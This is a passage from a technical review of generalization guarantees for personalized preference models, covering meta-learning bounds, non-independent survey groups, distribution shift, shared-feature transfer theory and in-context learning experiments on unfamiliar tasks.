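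This advice suits someone who wants to measure the loss of a finished predictor. An adaptive model needs more than one comparison from each rater, since the same comparison cannot serve both as context and as a test of the adaptation. Barreto and colleagues bring adaptation under their theory by treating it as part of the predictor, which then needs a fresh set of context examples from the same rater for every prediction. With 30 context examples and one comparison to predict, each rater must supply 31 comparisons, so 1,000 comparisons cover 32 raters. *How to distribute data across tasks for meta-learning?* (2021) supports a compromise, because it finds that when a large total number of examples is spread evenly over tasks, there is a single best balance between the number of tasks and the examples per task. Harder tasks need more examples each, which leaves room for fewer tasks. Barreto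 and colleagues' own experiments use far more than one comparison per rater, with 20 to 100 simulated raters and, by default, about 3,200 training comparisons for each.

### The price of choosing a predictor

Proposition 1 assumes the predictor was chosen without looking at the data in question, so it applies most directly to a finished model tested on new groups, where $m$ is the number of test groups. With the variance assumed above, the bound would be 0.06 for Eldagla and colleagues' 60 held-out annotators and 0.015 for Barreto and colleagues' 500 simulated held-out users.

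Training is another matter, because it picks whichever predictor does best on the training groups, and the winner usually owes part of its score to luck. Proposition 2 allows for this. Let $\tilde c$ be the predictor with the lowest training loss in a set $\mathcal C$, and $c^*$ the one with the lowest expected loss. Except with probability $\delta$, the expected loss of $\tilde c$ exceeds that of $c^*$ by no more than

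$$\inf_{\alpha}\left[4\alpha+2\cdot\frac{g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\,v}}{3m}\right],\qquad g=\ln\frac{2N_\alpha}{\delta}.$$

The variances in $v$ are now those of the predictor in $\mathcal C$ whose loss varies most. $N_\alpha$ is the number of predictors needed to approximate every predictor in $\mathcal C$ to within $\alpha$ in loss. The $\inf$ means that the bound uses the $\alpha$ that makes it smallest.

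$g$ grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so choosing from a million predictors instead of one makes it less than five times as large. With 1,000 groups, unlimited examples and a between-group variance of 0.01, the chosen predictor's expected loss would be at most 0.05 above that of the best one. With 14 groups, the same calculation gives a bound of 1.7, which is uninformative because a loss cannot exceed 1.

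Real model classes contain far more than a million predictors. If $\mathcal C$ contains every conceivable predictor for 1,000 users, 1,000 prompts and 10 responses per prompt, the bound based on Barreto and colleagues' general estimate of $N_\alpha$ is informative only beyond 100 million raters. Restricting the model can make the bound much tighter. For logistic regression on embeddings, they prove a version that does not depend on the number of users, prompts or responses, and with 1,000 raters and small weights it is about 0.22.

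Letting a predictor distinguish between people enlarges the set of predictors to choose from, which adds to the risk of choosing badly. That risk may be worth taking when people disagree, because the best predictor in the larger set may be much better than the best in the smaller one. If everyone agrees, the larger set brings no benefit and can only loosen the bound.

### An average, and not a promise to each group

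All these bounds concern the average over the task distribution. Baxter points out that a good average does not exclude very bad results on some tasks, and uses Markov's inequality to limit how common they can be. If the expected loss is at most 0.10, groups with a loss of 0.50 or more make up at most 20 per cent of the distribution, but the theorem does not identify which groups those are.

A rare group hardly affects the average. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the distribution and the model gets every one of its choices wrong, the expected loss rises by 0.01. The group may also be missing from training. Fourteen random draws miss it 87 per cent of the time, and 1,000 draws miss a group with a share of one in a thousand 37 per cent of the time. A population can therefore be absent from the training data and get useless predictions even when the same-distribution assumption holds exactly.

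A guarantee for one particular group has to rest on that group's own data or on an assumption about how it resembles the others. Without such an assumption, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, gives the amount of data needed. It takes about 185 randomly chosen test answers from the group to estimate a fixed predictor's loss on it to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, whereas adaptive models are meant for groups that supply 10 or 20.

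### Are countries and categories random draws?

Survey groups rarely meet the sampling condition. Zhao and colleagues used only 14 of the 138 countries in GlobalOpinionQA to save computing time, and picked them to span several continents. Their American categories include the Northeast and the South but not the Midwest or the West, and incomes above $100,000 and below $30,000 but nothing in between. A deliberate spread may serve a model better than a random draw, which could have produced nine European countries. But the "95 per cent" in the guarantee describes what would happen over repeated random draws, so it doesn't apply to a hand-picked list. The researchers did vary which listed groups they used for training and which for testing, but even a perfectly random split of that kind supports conclusions only about the listed groups.

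Even if we treat the 14 countries as draws from some larger process that produces national populations, the draws are not independent, because neighbours and former colonies inherited many of the same traits. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, estimated how much of the variation between nations is associated with geographical closeness and with shared cultural ancestry, which they inferred from how closely nations' languages are related. Ancestry accounted for roughly half of the variation in traditional versus secular values and roughly 80 per cent in survival versus self-expression values. They also simulated pairs of national traits that were unrelated, except that neighbouring countries tended to score alike on both. When this clustering was strong, ordinary regression found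 a relationship in up to 77 per cent of the simulated datasets, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. A preference model trained on a few countries can make the same error, because it also learns associations, such as which opinions occur together.

Pentina and Lampert (2015), in *Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks*, show how dependence between tasks weakens the guarantee. They draw a graph that links every pair of dependent tasks and sort the tasks into sets with no links inside them. For $m$ tasks, the number of sets needed (more exactly, a weighted count called the chromatic weight) is 1 if all tasks are independent and $m$ if all are linked. Dividing $m$ by this number gives the effective number of independent tasks, which determines how fast the group-level part of their bound shrinks. Researchers can also apply the bound to a subset of the tasks if they choose it before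 seeing the data.

To apply their rule to the 14 countries, suppose that the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand depend on one another, as do Germany, France and Spain, and also Brazil and Argentina, while the other five are independent. The rule then needs four sets, so the 14 countries count as 3.5. Keeping one country from each cluster, along with the five independent ones, is better because it leaves 8. With 8 groups instead of 14, the bound in the running example rises from 0.20 to 0.33.

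The American categories fare worse because they overlap. They come from eight attributes, and each category shares respondents with almost every category of the other seven. If we count categories that share respondents as dependent and all others as independent, no selection is worth more than five draws, the number the five religious categories provide. Even five is generous, since the theorem also requires each group's answers to come from a separate sample.

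Studies of individuals have far larger samples. Bose and colleagues trained LoRe on 643 PRISM users. With that many users, the bound for a fixed predictor would be 0.013 if the variance between people were again 0.01. The variance is probably higher, but even at 0.04 the bound would be only 0.023. If researchers split such a pool at random, the held-out users meet the sampling condition.

### How loose the bounds are

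The bounds describe the worst case, and the gap itself should usually be smaller in practice. If the losses of 14 independent groups have a variance of 0.01, their mean has a standard error of 0.027 and will usually fall within about 0.05 of the true mean, a quarter of the 0.20 that Proposition 1 allows. Most of the 0.20 comes from Bernstein's inequality, which would give 0.18 even if the groups did not differ at all. The more elementary Chebyshev's inequality gives 0.12 when the variance is 0.01.

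Older results are looser still. At 95 per cent confidence and with $\varepsilon=0.1$, Baxter's theorem requires about 130,000 tasks with 6,400 examples each, even when there is only one candidate to choose from, whereas Proposition 1 reaches 0.1 with 32 groups in the running example. Jose and Simeone also present their bounds as a guide to how the numbers of tasks and examples matter, not as the tightest available for a given method.

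Real groups may also share structure that the bounds ignore. Barreto and colleagues simulated raters who each like or dislike 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its share of adverbs. A typical training run included 60 of the 8,192 possible raters, fewer than 1 per cent. After 30 comparisons from each new user, the model still predicted about 77 per cent of choices correctly, because the new users' preferences depended on the same 13 properties. One program drew both the raters and the new users from the same distribution, so the sampling condition held by construction. When a bound is loose, the model does better on such groups, on average, than the bound guarantees. This does not help a population that the sampling would not have reached, because the average does not include it.

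## What is guaranteed when the new group comes from elsewhere

No guarantee is possible without an assumption that links the new group to the training groups. Suppose two populations give the same answers to all 15 context questions, but on a sixteenth, 80 per cent of the first population and 20 per cent of the second answer "yes". A model given only the 15 answers makes the same prediction for both. If it predicts 80 per cent "yes", it is right about the first population and off by 60 points on the second. A prediction of 50 per cent is off by 30 points on both, and any other prediction is off by more than 30 points on one of them.

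This argument holds for any training method, model size or number of training groups. A model can learn from training only which of the two patterns was more common among the training groups. In the earlier example of blunt and gentle replies, if 90 per cent of those groups followed the first pattern, an ideal predictor gives 74 per cent, which is off by 54 points for a population that follows the second. More context questions help only if the two populations answer at least one of them differently, and one can build the same example with populations that answer 1,500 questions identically.

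The example is a worst case. Real populations that agree on 15 varied questions may well roughly agree on the sixteenth too, but that is an assumption about which populations exist. Theorists have tried assuming either that the new group's data resemble the training data or that its preferences depend on the same features.

### Adding a term for the shift

A bound of the first type takes the error on the training groups and adds a term for the distance between them and the new group. Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2021), in *Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, prove one for the technique behind Meta Reward Modeling, in which the program takes a gradient step from a learned starting point $w$. Let $F(w)$ be the expected loss after that step, averaged over the $m$ training groups, and $F_{\text{new}}(w)$ the expected loss after the same step for a new group. Then for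 every $w$,

$$|F_{\text{new}}(w)-F(w)|\le\frac{4\alpha G^2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|p_{\text{new}}-p_i\|_{TV}+(M+2\alpha G^2)\,\|p_{\text{new}}-\bar p\|_{TV}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the distribution of group $i$'s data, $\bar p$ is the average of these distributions, $\alpha$ is the step size, $G$ bounds the gradients and $M$ bounds the loss. The total-variation distance $\|\cdot\|_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same data.

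If everyone judges the same pairs of responses, the distance is the average difference in choice probabilities. Suppose this difference between the new group and the training average is 20 percentage points, and the step size is small enough to ignore the terms with $\alpha$. The new group's loss is then within $0.2M$ of the training groups' average.

The theorem assumes that the loss is strongly convex, so it curves upwards at least as steeply as some parabola in every direction and has a single lowest point. The Bradley–Terry loss isn't strongly convex by itself, because the loss on a comparison stays the same under any change of weights that preserves the score difference. Adding a penalty on large weights makes it strongly convex when the features are fixed, but not when the program trains the features too, as Meta Reward Modeling does. The inequality itself requires only limits on the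 loss and its derivatives. Convexity matters for the companion result that, with $n$ examples per group, training comes within an error of order $1/(mn)$ of the best starting point for the training groups. For a new group, the error is of order $1/(mn)$ plus the shift term.

The shift term doesn't depend on the number of context examples. A cruder proof would give a term that grows with each example, but Fallah and colleagues avoid this by pairing draws from the two distributions so that they coincide as often as possible. The term doesn't shrink with more examples either, so a group that supplies 1,000 labels gets the same guarantee as one that supplies 5.

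Jose, Simeone and Durisi (2020), in *Transfer Meta-Learning*, let the whole distribution of groups change between training and use. They give the example of a health application whose training users have different health profiles from the population that later uses it. Let $P$ be the distribution of a group's dataset in training and $P'$ its distribution in use. The average difference between the training loss and the loss in use is at most

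$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sqrt{2\sigma^2\big(D(P\,\|\,P')+I(U;Z_i)\big)}$$

plus a term for the limited number of examples per group. As in the earlier bound by Jose and Simeone, $I(U;Z_i)$ measures how strongly the shared part of the model depends on group $i$'s data. The new element is $D(P\,\|\,P')$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. With unlimited groups and examples the other terms should vanish, which leaves $\sqrt{2\sigma^2 D}$, or $\sqrt{D/2}$ for losses between 0 and 1.

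They also prove a version that holds with high probability instead of on average. It replaces the divergence with a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more likely each training group was to appear in training than in use.

### Why more training data does not remove it

More training data gives a more precise estimate of $P$ but does not change the distance from $P$ to $P'$. In the high-probability version, the sum of log-likelihood ratios grows in proportion to the number of groups, so it does not shrink toward zero when divided by that number.

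Extra examples per group can even raise the divergence, because larger datasets are easier to tell apart. Suppose the training population picks the first response in each pair 80 per cent of the time and the new population picks it 20 per cent of the time. With one comparison per dataset, the shift term of Jose and colleagues is 0.64. With three, it is 1.12, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 1.

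*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2025) gives a more recent bound that divides the divergence by the number of examples. This removes the growth, so the term stays at 0.64 here. Total variation gives 0.60, and no bound that covers every predictor could be lower, because a predictor that always picks the first response errs 20 per cent of the time on the training population and 80 per cent of the time on the new one.

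Training on data from the target population reduces the shift term. Jose and colleagues allow some training groups to come from this population and multiply the term by the weight that training gives to the other groups. Setting that weight to zero removes the term, but the model must then learn only from the target groups, and there may be very few of them.

### When the shift term becomes useless

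If the new group's data could never have occurred in training, its total-variation distance from every training group is 1, and the bound of Fallah and colleagues becomes $M+6\alpha G^2$. This bound is vacuous because two losses between 0 and $M$ cannot differ by more than $M$. A vacuous bound is not evidence that the model fails, since a group that writes in a language absent from training is at distance 1 even if it has the same preferences as every other group.

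Suppose a share $u$ of the groups encountered in use are of a kind absent from training, the rest are distributed as in training, and one can always tell from a dataset which kind of group it came from. Then the divergence is $D=\ln\frac{1}{1-u}$.

| Share of groups absent from training | Divergence | Shift term |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 1.07 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

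The value for 10 per cent applies only to the average over everyone in use, nine tenths of whom are of a familiar kind. For the missing kind alone, the share is 100 per cent and the divergence is infinite. Jose and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that any dataset that can occur in training can also occur in use.

The same assumption also excludes a less worrying case, in which a model is trained on 60 groups and then used by only one of them. If the groups' datasets can always be told apart, the divergence is infinite because the other 59 groups never appear in use. Liu proves a separate bound for models trained on a broad set of groups and used on a narrow one. This bound adds up a contribution from every training group and divides by the number of training groups of the target kind, so adding many weakly related groups brings little benefit and can make the bound worse. The divisor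 is zero for a population with no groups in training, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

Nobody can calculate any of these distances without data from the missing population. By the chain rule for divergences, a shift in preference data splits into three parts: different prompts, different candidate responses to the same prompt, and different choices between the same responses. A developer can estimate the first two from unlabelled conversations. Estimating the third requires the population's choices, and a few may not be enough. In the example of the two populations, the distance is 0 on each of the 15 context questions and 0.6 on the sixteenth, so a developer with only the 15 answers would see no sign of a shift.

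*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) gives a bound for networks that learn from examples in their input, as Group Preference Optimization does. The bound measures shift with a Wasserstein distance, which stays moderate when the new inputs are close to the old ones, even if they don't overlap. The bound therefore loosens less under new wording or topics, provided that similar inputs have similar answers. But its proof assumes the same task distribution in training and in use, so it covers new questions but not a new mix of groups. *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization* (2025), which tightens the older kind of bound, also assumes that all tasks come from a single environment.

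### Groups that share the same features

A distance between distributions can greatly overstate how different two groups are for the purpose of learning. If one group prefers long replies and another prefers short ones, they choose differently on almost every pair, but length explains both groups' choices. A model that has learned to measure length needs only a few labels from the second group, wherever that group comes from, to learn that length has a negative weight for it.

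Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, prove guarantees of this type for methods that, like the reward-feature model and LoRe, fit only new weights on features learned in training. In one of the cases they work out, the probability of a positive label is

$$P(\text{label}=1\mid x)=\sigma\big(w\cdot B^{\top}x\big),$$

where $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, $B$ reduces it to $r$ features and $w$ holds the task's weights. If $x$ is the difference between the embeddings of two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model with shared reward features. With $m$ training groups, $n$ comparisons from each and $k$ labels from the new group, the new group's loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

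$$\frac1\nu\left(\sqrt{\frac{d\,r^2}{mn}}+\sqrt{\frac rn}\right)+\sqrt{\frac rk},$$

up to constants and logarithms.

The last term is the error from fitting $r$ weights to $k$ labels. A model that learned the new group from scratch would have $\sqrt{d/k}$ instead. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers and 5 features, as in LoRe's experiments on PRISM, it would need about 800 times as many labels to make this term equally small. The rest of the bound comes from errors in the learned features, and it shrinks as training data accumulate. The new group can come from any distribution, but the proof assumes that its preferences are a weighting of the same $r$ features.

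The diversity of the training groups is measured by $\nu$, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $ww^{\top}$ over those groups. It is low when some combination of features gets little weight across the groups. Suppose there are two features and all weights have length 1. If half the groups care only about the first feature and half only about the second, $\nu=0.5$. If only one group in a hundred cares about the second, $\nu=0.01$, and errors in the features count 50 times as much in the bound. If no group cares about it, $\nu=0$ and the bound is infinite. Tripuraneni and colleagues explain that training then cannot distinguish the true feature from a spurious one, since no training label depends on the difference. Their general definition also covers groups that narrowly miss the diversity condition, but with a fixed extra error that more data doesn't remove.

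In *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2020) reach a similar result for predicting numerical scores. Their main theorem averages over new tasks whose weights point in varied directions, and a remark extends it to any single fixed task, with a bound at most $r$ times larger. They show that when the tasks are diverse and share features, training can pool the examples from all tasks to learn those features. Extra examples per task then keep helping, which is not guaranteed if the tasks are only known to be drawn at random.

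The guarantees also require a condition on the inputs. For every direction in which the new task's inputs vary, the inputs of at least a constant fraction of the training tasks must also vary. For preference data, this means that the responses people compared in training must have differed in the ways that matter to the new group. Zhang and colleagues found that the responses in their sampled sets were homogeneous, which makes this condition hard to meet.

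Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, apply this theory to reward models with personal weights. They assume that each user's true reward is a weighted combination of the shared features and that the users' weights together span the feature space. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies how much of this diversity is necessary, using regret as the measure: the total shortfall in reward compared with always giving each user the best response.

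Kang shows that the users' weights need to cover only those directions in feature space that could change which response is best for someone. If they do, and each user's best response beats the others by a clear margin, a simple learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. If they don't, the regret of every learner in a broad class keeps growing, at least logarithmically. But the theorems concern a fixed, finite set of returning users, and a newcomer may care about a direction that made no difference to any of them.

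These conditions are hard to check in real data. *Provable Sample-Efficient Transfer Learning Conditional Diffusion Models via Representation Learning* (2025), which studies a type of generative model, calls the diversity assumption "hard to verify in practice" and proves a second result without it. That result again assumes that all tasks are drawn from one distribution, and its main term shrinks only as the number of tasks grows. A developer can check whether the training users' fitted weights are well spread over the learned features, but not whether those features include everything that matters to people outside the data.

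The theorem for logistic regression also requires $n$, the number of comparisons from each training rater, to be at least a sufficiently large constant times the embedding dimension $d$. For embeddings of 4,096 numbers, that means thousands of comparisons per rater, whereas PRISM has a median of 19. The theory explains why transfer to an outside group can work, but its numerical guarantee doesn't cover models trained on so few comparisons per rater. More recent methods, including those of Eldagla and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, rely on the same sample-size condition.

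### A group that needs a missing feature

Suppose three independent features determine people's preferences: the length of a reply, its warmth, and whether it addresses an older person by a respectful title. Nobody in training cared about titles, so the model has learned only the first two features. The new group gives these features weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 1, in that order.

However many labels the group supplies, the model can only choose weights for length and warmth. The best choice keeps the group's own weights on these two, 0.2 and 0.2, and leaves out the third. The angle $\theta$ between this direction and the true one satisfies

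$$\cos\theta=\frac{\sqrt{0.2^2+0.2^2}}{\sqrt{0.2^2+0.2^2+1^2}}=0.27,$$

so $\theta$ is 74 degrees. If the differences between responses are equally spread in all directions, the model and the group disagree on a share $\theta/180°$ of pairs. The accuracy therefore stops near 59 per cent, even if the group always picks the response that scores higher by its own standards. If its choices are also somewhat random, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the accuracy is lower still.

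The loss depends on how much the missing feature matters to the group:

| Weights on length, warmth and titles | Angle | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0.2 | 8° | 96% |
| 1, 1, 1 | 35° | 80% |
| 0.2, 0.2, 1 | 74° | 59% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 90° | 50% |

Being missing from the training data therefore does not by itself make a population's preferences hard to predict. The model comes close to perfect accuracy for the group in the first row, whose main concerns were present in training, but does no better than guessing in the last row.

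Correlated features can reduce the error. If replies with a respectful title also tend to be longer, with a correlation of 0.5, the model can use length as a stand-in for titles. For the group with weights 0.2, 0.2 and 1, the highest possible accuracy then rises from 59 to 72 per cent, assuming the feature differences are normally distributed with equal variance. This gain depends on the correlation staying the same. If another language model writes the replies and the correlation becomes −0.5, the same fitted weights do worse than guessing, getting 42 per cent of pairs right.

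The fitted weights give no warning. As labels accumulate, they settle on stable values, and the uncertainty that Shenfeld and colleagues estimate still shrinks.

LoRe can fail even when no feature is missing, because Bose and colleagues restrict the weights it can use.

### A test on the group itself

One guarantee survives any shift, because it makes no use of the training data. Take the finished model, including whatever adaptation it has made to the new group, and test it on $N$ fresh labels from that group. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95 per cent confidence the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by no more than

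$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2N}}.$$

This margin is about 0.30 with 20 labels, 0.10 with 200 and 0.04 with 1,000. If the model predicts 15 of 20 choices correctly, its true accuracy could be between 45 and 100 per cent, so the test doesn't rule out guessing. With 150 of 200 correct, the range is 65 to 85 per cent. An exact binomial calculation gives a somewhat tighter range for small samples. For 15 of 20 it is 51 to 91 per cent, which only just excludes guessing.

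The test labels must be ones that nobody has used to adapt the model or to choose between models. If a group provides 50 labels and 20 are used for adaptation, the remaining 30 give a margin of 0.25. If a developer tries ten models on the same 200 test labels and keeps the best, the margin must widen from 0.10 to 0.12 to cover all ten.

The labels must also be drawn independently from the people and questions the model will be used for. As in Barreto and colleagues' bound, the number of people matters as well as the number of labels. In the extreme case, the model predicts all of a person's labels correctly or none of them, so 200 labels from ten people carry only as much information as ten independent labels, and the margin is 0.43. A test on survey questions about politics also gives no guarantee for requests for medical advice, even if the same people answer both.

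Even a good test result is an average over questions, so it doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction on any single one. To learn how a population splits on the sixteenth question, someone has to ask its members. If the only possible splits are 80/20 and 20/80, the majority answer among seven randomly chosen members identifies the right one about 97 per cent of the time.

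## What adaptation does with an unfamiliar group

A program might learn from its training groups that there are two equally common kinds of group, one that says yes to a certain type of question 90 per cent of the time and one that does so 60 per cent of the time. If it applies Bayes' rule exactly to a new group, it weights each kind by how well that kind explains the answers so far, then averages the two predictions using those weights. Before it sees any answers, it predicts a yes with 75 per cent probability.

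Now suppose that a new group says yes only 30 per cent of the time, and that its first ten answers include three yeses. A group of the first kind would produce that sequence with probability $0.9^3\times 0.1^7$, about 7 in 100 million, and a group of the second kind with probability $0.6^3\times 0.4^7$, about 35 in 100,000. The second is some 4,900 times as likely, so the program gives it a probability above 99.9 per cent and predicts a 60 per cent chance of yes, 30 points too high. Each further answer multiplies the odds in favour of the second kind by about 2.3 on average, but the prediction stays at about 60 per cent.

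The same limit applies to any exact Bayesian learner. Its prediction is a weighted average of the predictions for the groups to which its prior gives some probability (the prior's support), so it can't fall outside the range of those predictions. As answers accumulate, the weight gathers on whichever group in the support best matches the new one. Replacing the two kinds with a continuous range doesn't remove the limit. If the program starts by treating every rate between 60 and 90 per cent as equally likely, it predicts 65 per cent after three yeses in ten and never goes below 60.

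A tiny prior probability is better than none only if the group supplies enough answers. Suppose the program's prior includes a third kind of group that says yes 30 per cent of the time and makes up one group in a thousand. After ten answers, three of them yes, the program gives this kind a probability of 1 per cent. In the same proportion, 40 answers raise the probability to 76 per cent and 50 raise it to 95 per cent. A new group typically provides 10 or 20 answers, so the predictions for a very rare kind of group are almost as bad as those for a missing one.

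### Recognising an old task or learning a new one

A trained network only approximates Bayes' rule, so it need not share this limit. Researchers have studied the question using transformers trained on artificial tasks with known right answers. These transformers learn in context, which means they learn from examples in the input while their parameters stay fixed, as in Group Preference Optimization. In a discouraging early result, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* that a transformer trained on several kinds of function tended to handle an unfamiliar one by applying whichever training function best fitted the examples, as the two-group program does.

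Later experiments found that transformers can also use a more general strategy. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tested one setup in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that closely resembles the yes/no example. Each task is an urn with its own mix of ball types, and the network is given a series of draws and predicts the next. They compared the network with two exact predictors. The memorising predictor treats the urn as one of those in training. The generalising predictor treats it as coming from the distribution that produced the training urns, in which every mix is equally likely, so its predictions roughly follow the observed frequencies. With two types of ball and three yeses in ten draws, it gives the next draw a $(3+1)/(10+2)$, or 33 per cent, chance of being a yes.

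Networks trained on few urns behaved like the memorising predictor, and networks trained on many behaved like the generalising one. At intermediate numbers, a network could behave much like the generalising predictor early in training and more like the memorising one later. Memorising usually fits the training tasks better, so a developer who watched only the training loss would see this change as an improvement.

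The generalising predictor can adapt to any urn because its training distribution covers every possible mix. If the training urns had all contained between 60 and 90 per cent yes balls, it too would never predict less than 60 per cent. New urns from the training distribution correspond to held-out groups, not to a population missing from training.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) show in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* that one network can contain both behaviours. They trained small transformers on rolls of biased dice. Three common dice supplied 90 per cent of the training data, and a varying number of rare dice supplied the rest. When the rolls came from a common die, the network's internal state was close to a weighted average of three vectors, one per common die, with weights near the exact Bayesian probabilities. Information about unfamiliar dice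 lay in directions almost perpendicular to these vectors. Removing the perpendicular directions destroyed 96 per cent of what the network gained from seeing rolls of an unfamiliar die, but 4 per cent of the gain for common dice. Removing the vectors for the common dice had the opposite effect.

The network switched to the general behaviour when there were many rare dice with little data on each. When Yan and colleagues kept the data per rare die constant as the number of dice grew, this switch did not occur within the range they could test. A wider network only delayed the switch. These results are mildly encouraging for preference data, which often consist of a few answers from each of many people.

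Yan and colleagues also looked for signs of retrieval in an ordinary language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it up to 128 statements by one of three personas and expressed its internal state as a mixture of three persona vectors. The weight on the correct persona rose from one third to 0.95. The weights add up to 1 by construction, so a high weight on one persona shows only that it fits better than the other two.

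### How widely the training tasks must range

The most direct test of reach comes from Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*. A task in their experiments is a list $w$ of ten weights, and the network must learn the rule

$$y=w\cdot x+\text{noise}$$

from 50 examples of inputs $x$ and outputs $y$. In a preference model, $w$ would be a group's weights on ten features. All the lists have length 1, so the possible tasks form the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. The researchers drew the training tasks from a cap of this sphere, meaning all directions within some angle of a fixed centre. A cap with a half-angle of 15 degrees contains only similar tasks, one of 90 degrees is half the sphere, and one of 180 degrees is all of it. They trained twelve transformers, on caps from 15 to 180 degrees, and tested each at every distance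 from the centre out to the opposite pole.

Up to a half-angle of about 120 degrees, the networks had low error only on tasks inside their cap. Beyond 120 degrees, the error was about equally low on all tasks, including tasks near the opposite pole that were some 55 degrees from the closest training task. When the researchers added noise with a quarter of the signal's variance, the threshold rose to about 135 degrees.

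An exact Bayesian learner could not have done this because, as Goddard and colleagues point out, it can do no better than pick the task in the cap closest to the true one. Their transformers outperformed such a learner near the opposite pole even when trained on caps of only 45 degrees, well below the threshold. This was possible only because they had not learned the exact Bayesian solution for their training tasks.

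The 120-degree threshold is stricter than it may sound. In ten dimensions most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a cap of 120 degrees contains about 94 per cent of all tasks and one of 135 degrees over 99 per cent. A cap of 105 degrees, with 78 per cent, was too narrow. But the share of tasks covered doesn't seem to determine the threshold, which stayed near 120 degrees in three dimensions, where such a cap contains 75 per cent.

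The number of layers made no difference to the threshold either, but changing the type of task sometimes did. When the rule to be learned was a small nonlinear network, the threshold was about 60 or 135 degrees, depending on how the researchers drew the parameters. With yes/no labels, it was about 135 degrees. This version is the closest to a preference model because the label depends only on whether $w\cdot x$ is positive, which corresponds to a person who always chooses the higher-scoring of two responses.

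Goddard and colleagues then varied the number of training tasks as well, from 4 to 2,048, and trained 480 networks in all. They counted an error as low if it was below 1 per cent of the largest possible error, and found three regimes:

| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks outside the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | High error | High error |
| Many, from a narrow cap | Low error | High error |
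| Many, from a wide cap | Low error | Low error |

The number and spread of training tasks interact. Networks trained on a few tasks from a wide cap did badly even on new tasks from that cap, perhaps because the training tasks were too sparse. Testing on randomly held-out tasks reveals this failure but cannot distinguish the specialised networks in the second row from the general ones in the third, since both pass.

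In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) derive how many training tasks a simplified transformer needs to generalise to new ones. The model keeps linear attention but leaves out the normalisation and extra layers that make a full transformer hard to analyse. With long contexts and plenty of training data, the difference between its error on new tasks and its error on training tasks shrinks steadily as distinct training tasks are added, and reaches zero once there are more of them than there are dimensions. A predictor that only memorises would need a number of tasks that grows exponentially with the dimension.

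By this rule, the 643 PRISM users in Bose and colleagues' training data for LoRe would be plenty if people's preferences varied in 20 dimensions, but too few if they varied in 4,096. However, the theory assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, and that this distribution varies equally in every direction.

### Directions absent from training

Even a narrow cap contains some variation in all ten dimensions. Training groups might instead not differ at all in some respect. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, model this by drawing the training tasks from a subspace, a flat slice of the task space with $r$ dimensions. If new tasks come from a slice tilted by an angle $\theta$, then even with unlimited examples the expected squared error of a linear-attention model is

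$$r\sin^2\theta+\sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The signal itself has variance $r$, so $\sin^2\theta$ is the share of it that the model misses: 25 per cent at 30 degrees, 75 per cent at 60 degrees and everything at 90 degrees. The trained model projects whatever it infers from the examples onto the directions that varied in training, and so discards the rest. This is the geometry that limited accuracy to 59 per cent in the earlier example of respectful titles.

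The second result is more hopeful. If half the training tasks come from one slice and half from another at right angles to it, the model can learn tasks at any angle in between, even though no training task combined the two. For five-dimensional slices without noise, about 100 examples bring the error below a tenth of the signal. Small GPT-2 models, which are full transformers, behaved as both theorems predict. Applied to preferences, this would mean that training on some groups that care only about length and others that care only about warmth can prepare a model for a group that cares about both. It would not prepare the model for a group that cares about titles, however many length and warmth groups were included.

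*Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) reports the same kind of failure. The researchers trained transformers on problems with 20 inputs but let the inputs vary in only ten dimensions, then tested them on inputs that varied in the other ten. Least squares, the standard method of fitting weights by minimising the squared errors, worked equally well on both, but the transformers failed on the second set. They failed in much the same way when the researchers restricted the tasks instead of the inputs. Preference data restricts inputs in a similar way if the candidate responses never differ in some quality, as Zhang and colleagues found for traditional values.

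The failure was visible in the network's internal states. Hill and colleagues used some familiar prompts to define a region that should contain the internal states of 95 per cent of such prompts. The region contained the states of 94 per cent of further familiar prompts, but only 19 per cent of prompts from the missing dimensions. A similar check might flag unfamiliar groups, but this one detected prompts with unfamiliar inputs, and a new group may answer the same questions as everyone else.

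Most real cases probably lie between full variation and none. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derive the exact error of linear attention for any mismatch in how tasks vary. The main idea is visible in a simpler measure that they use for comparison,

$$\frac1d\,\mathrm{tr}\big(C_{\text{test}}\,C_{\text{train}}^{-1}\big),$$

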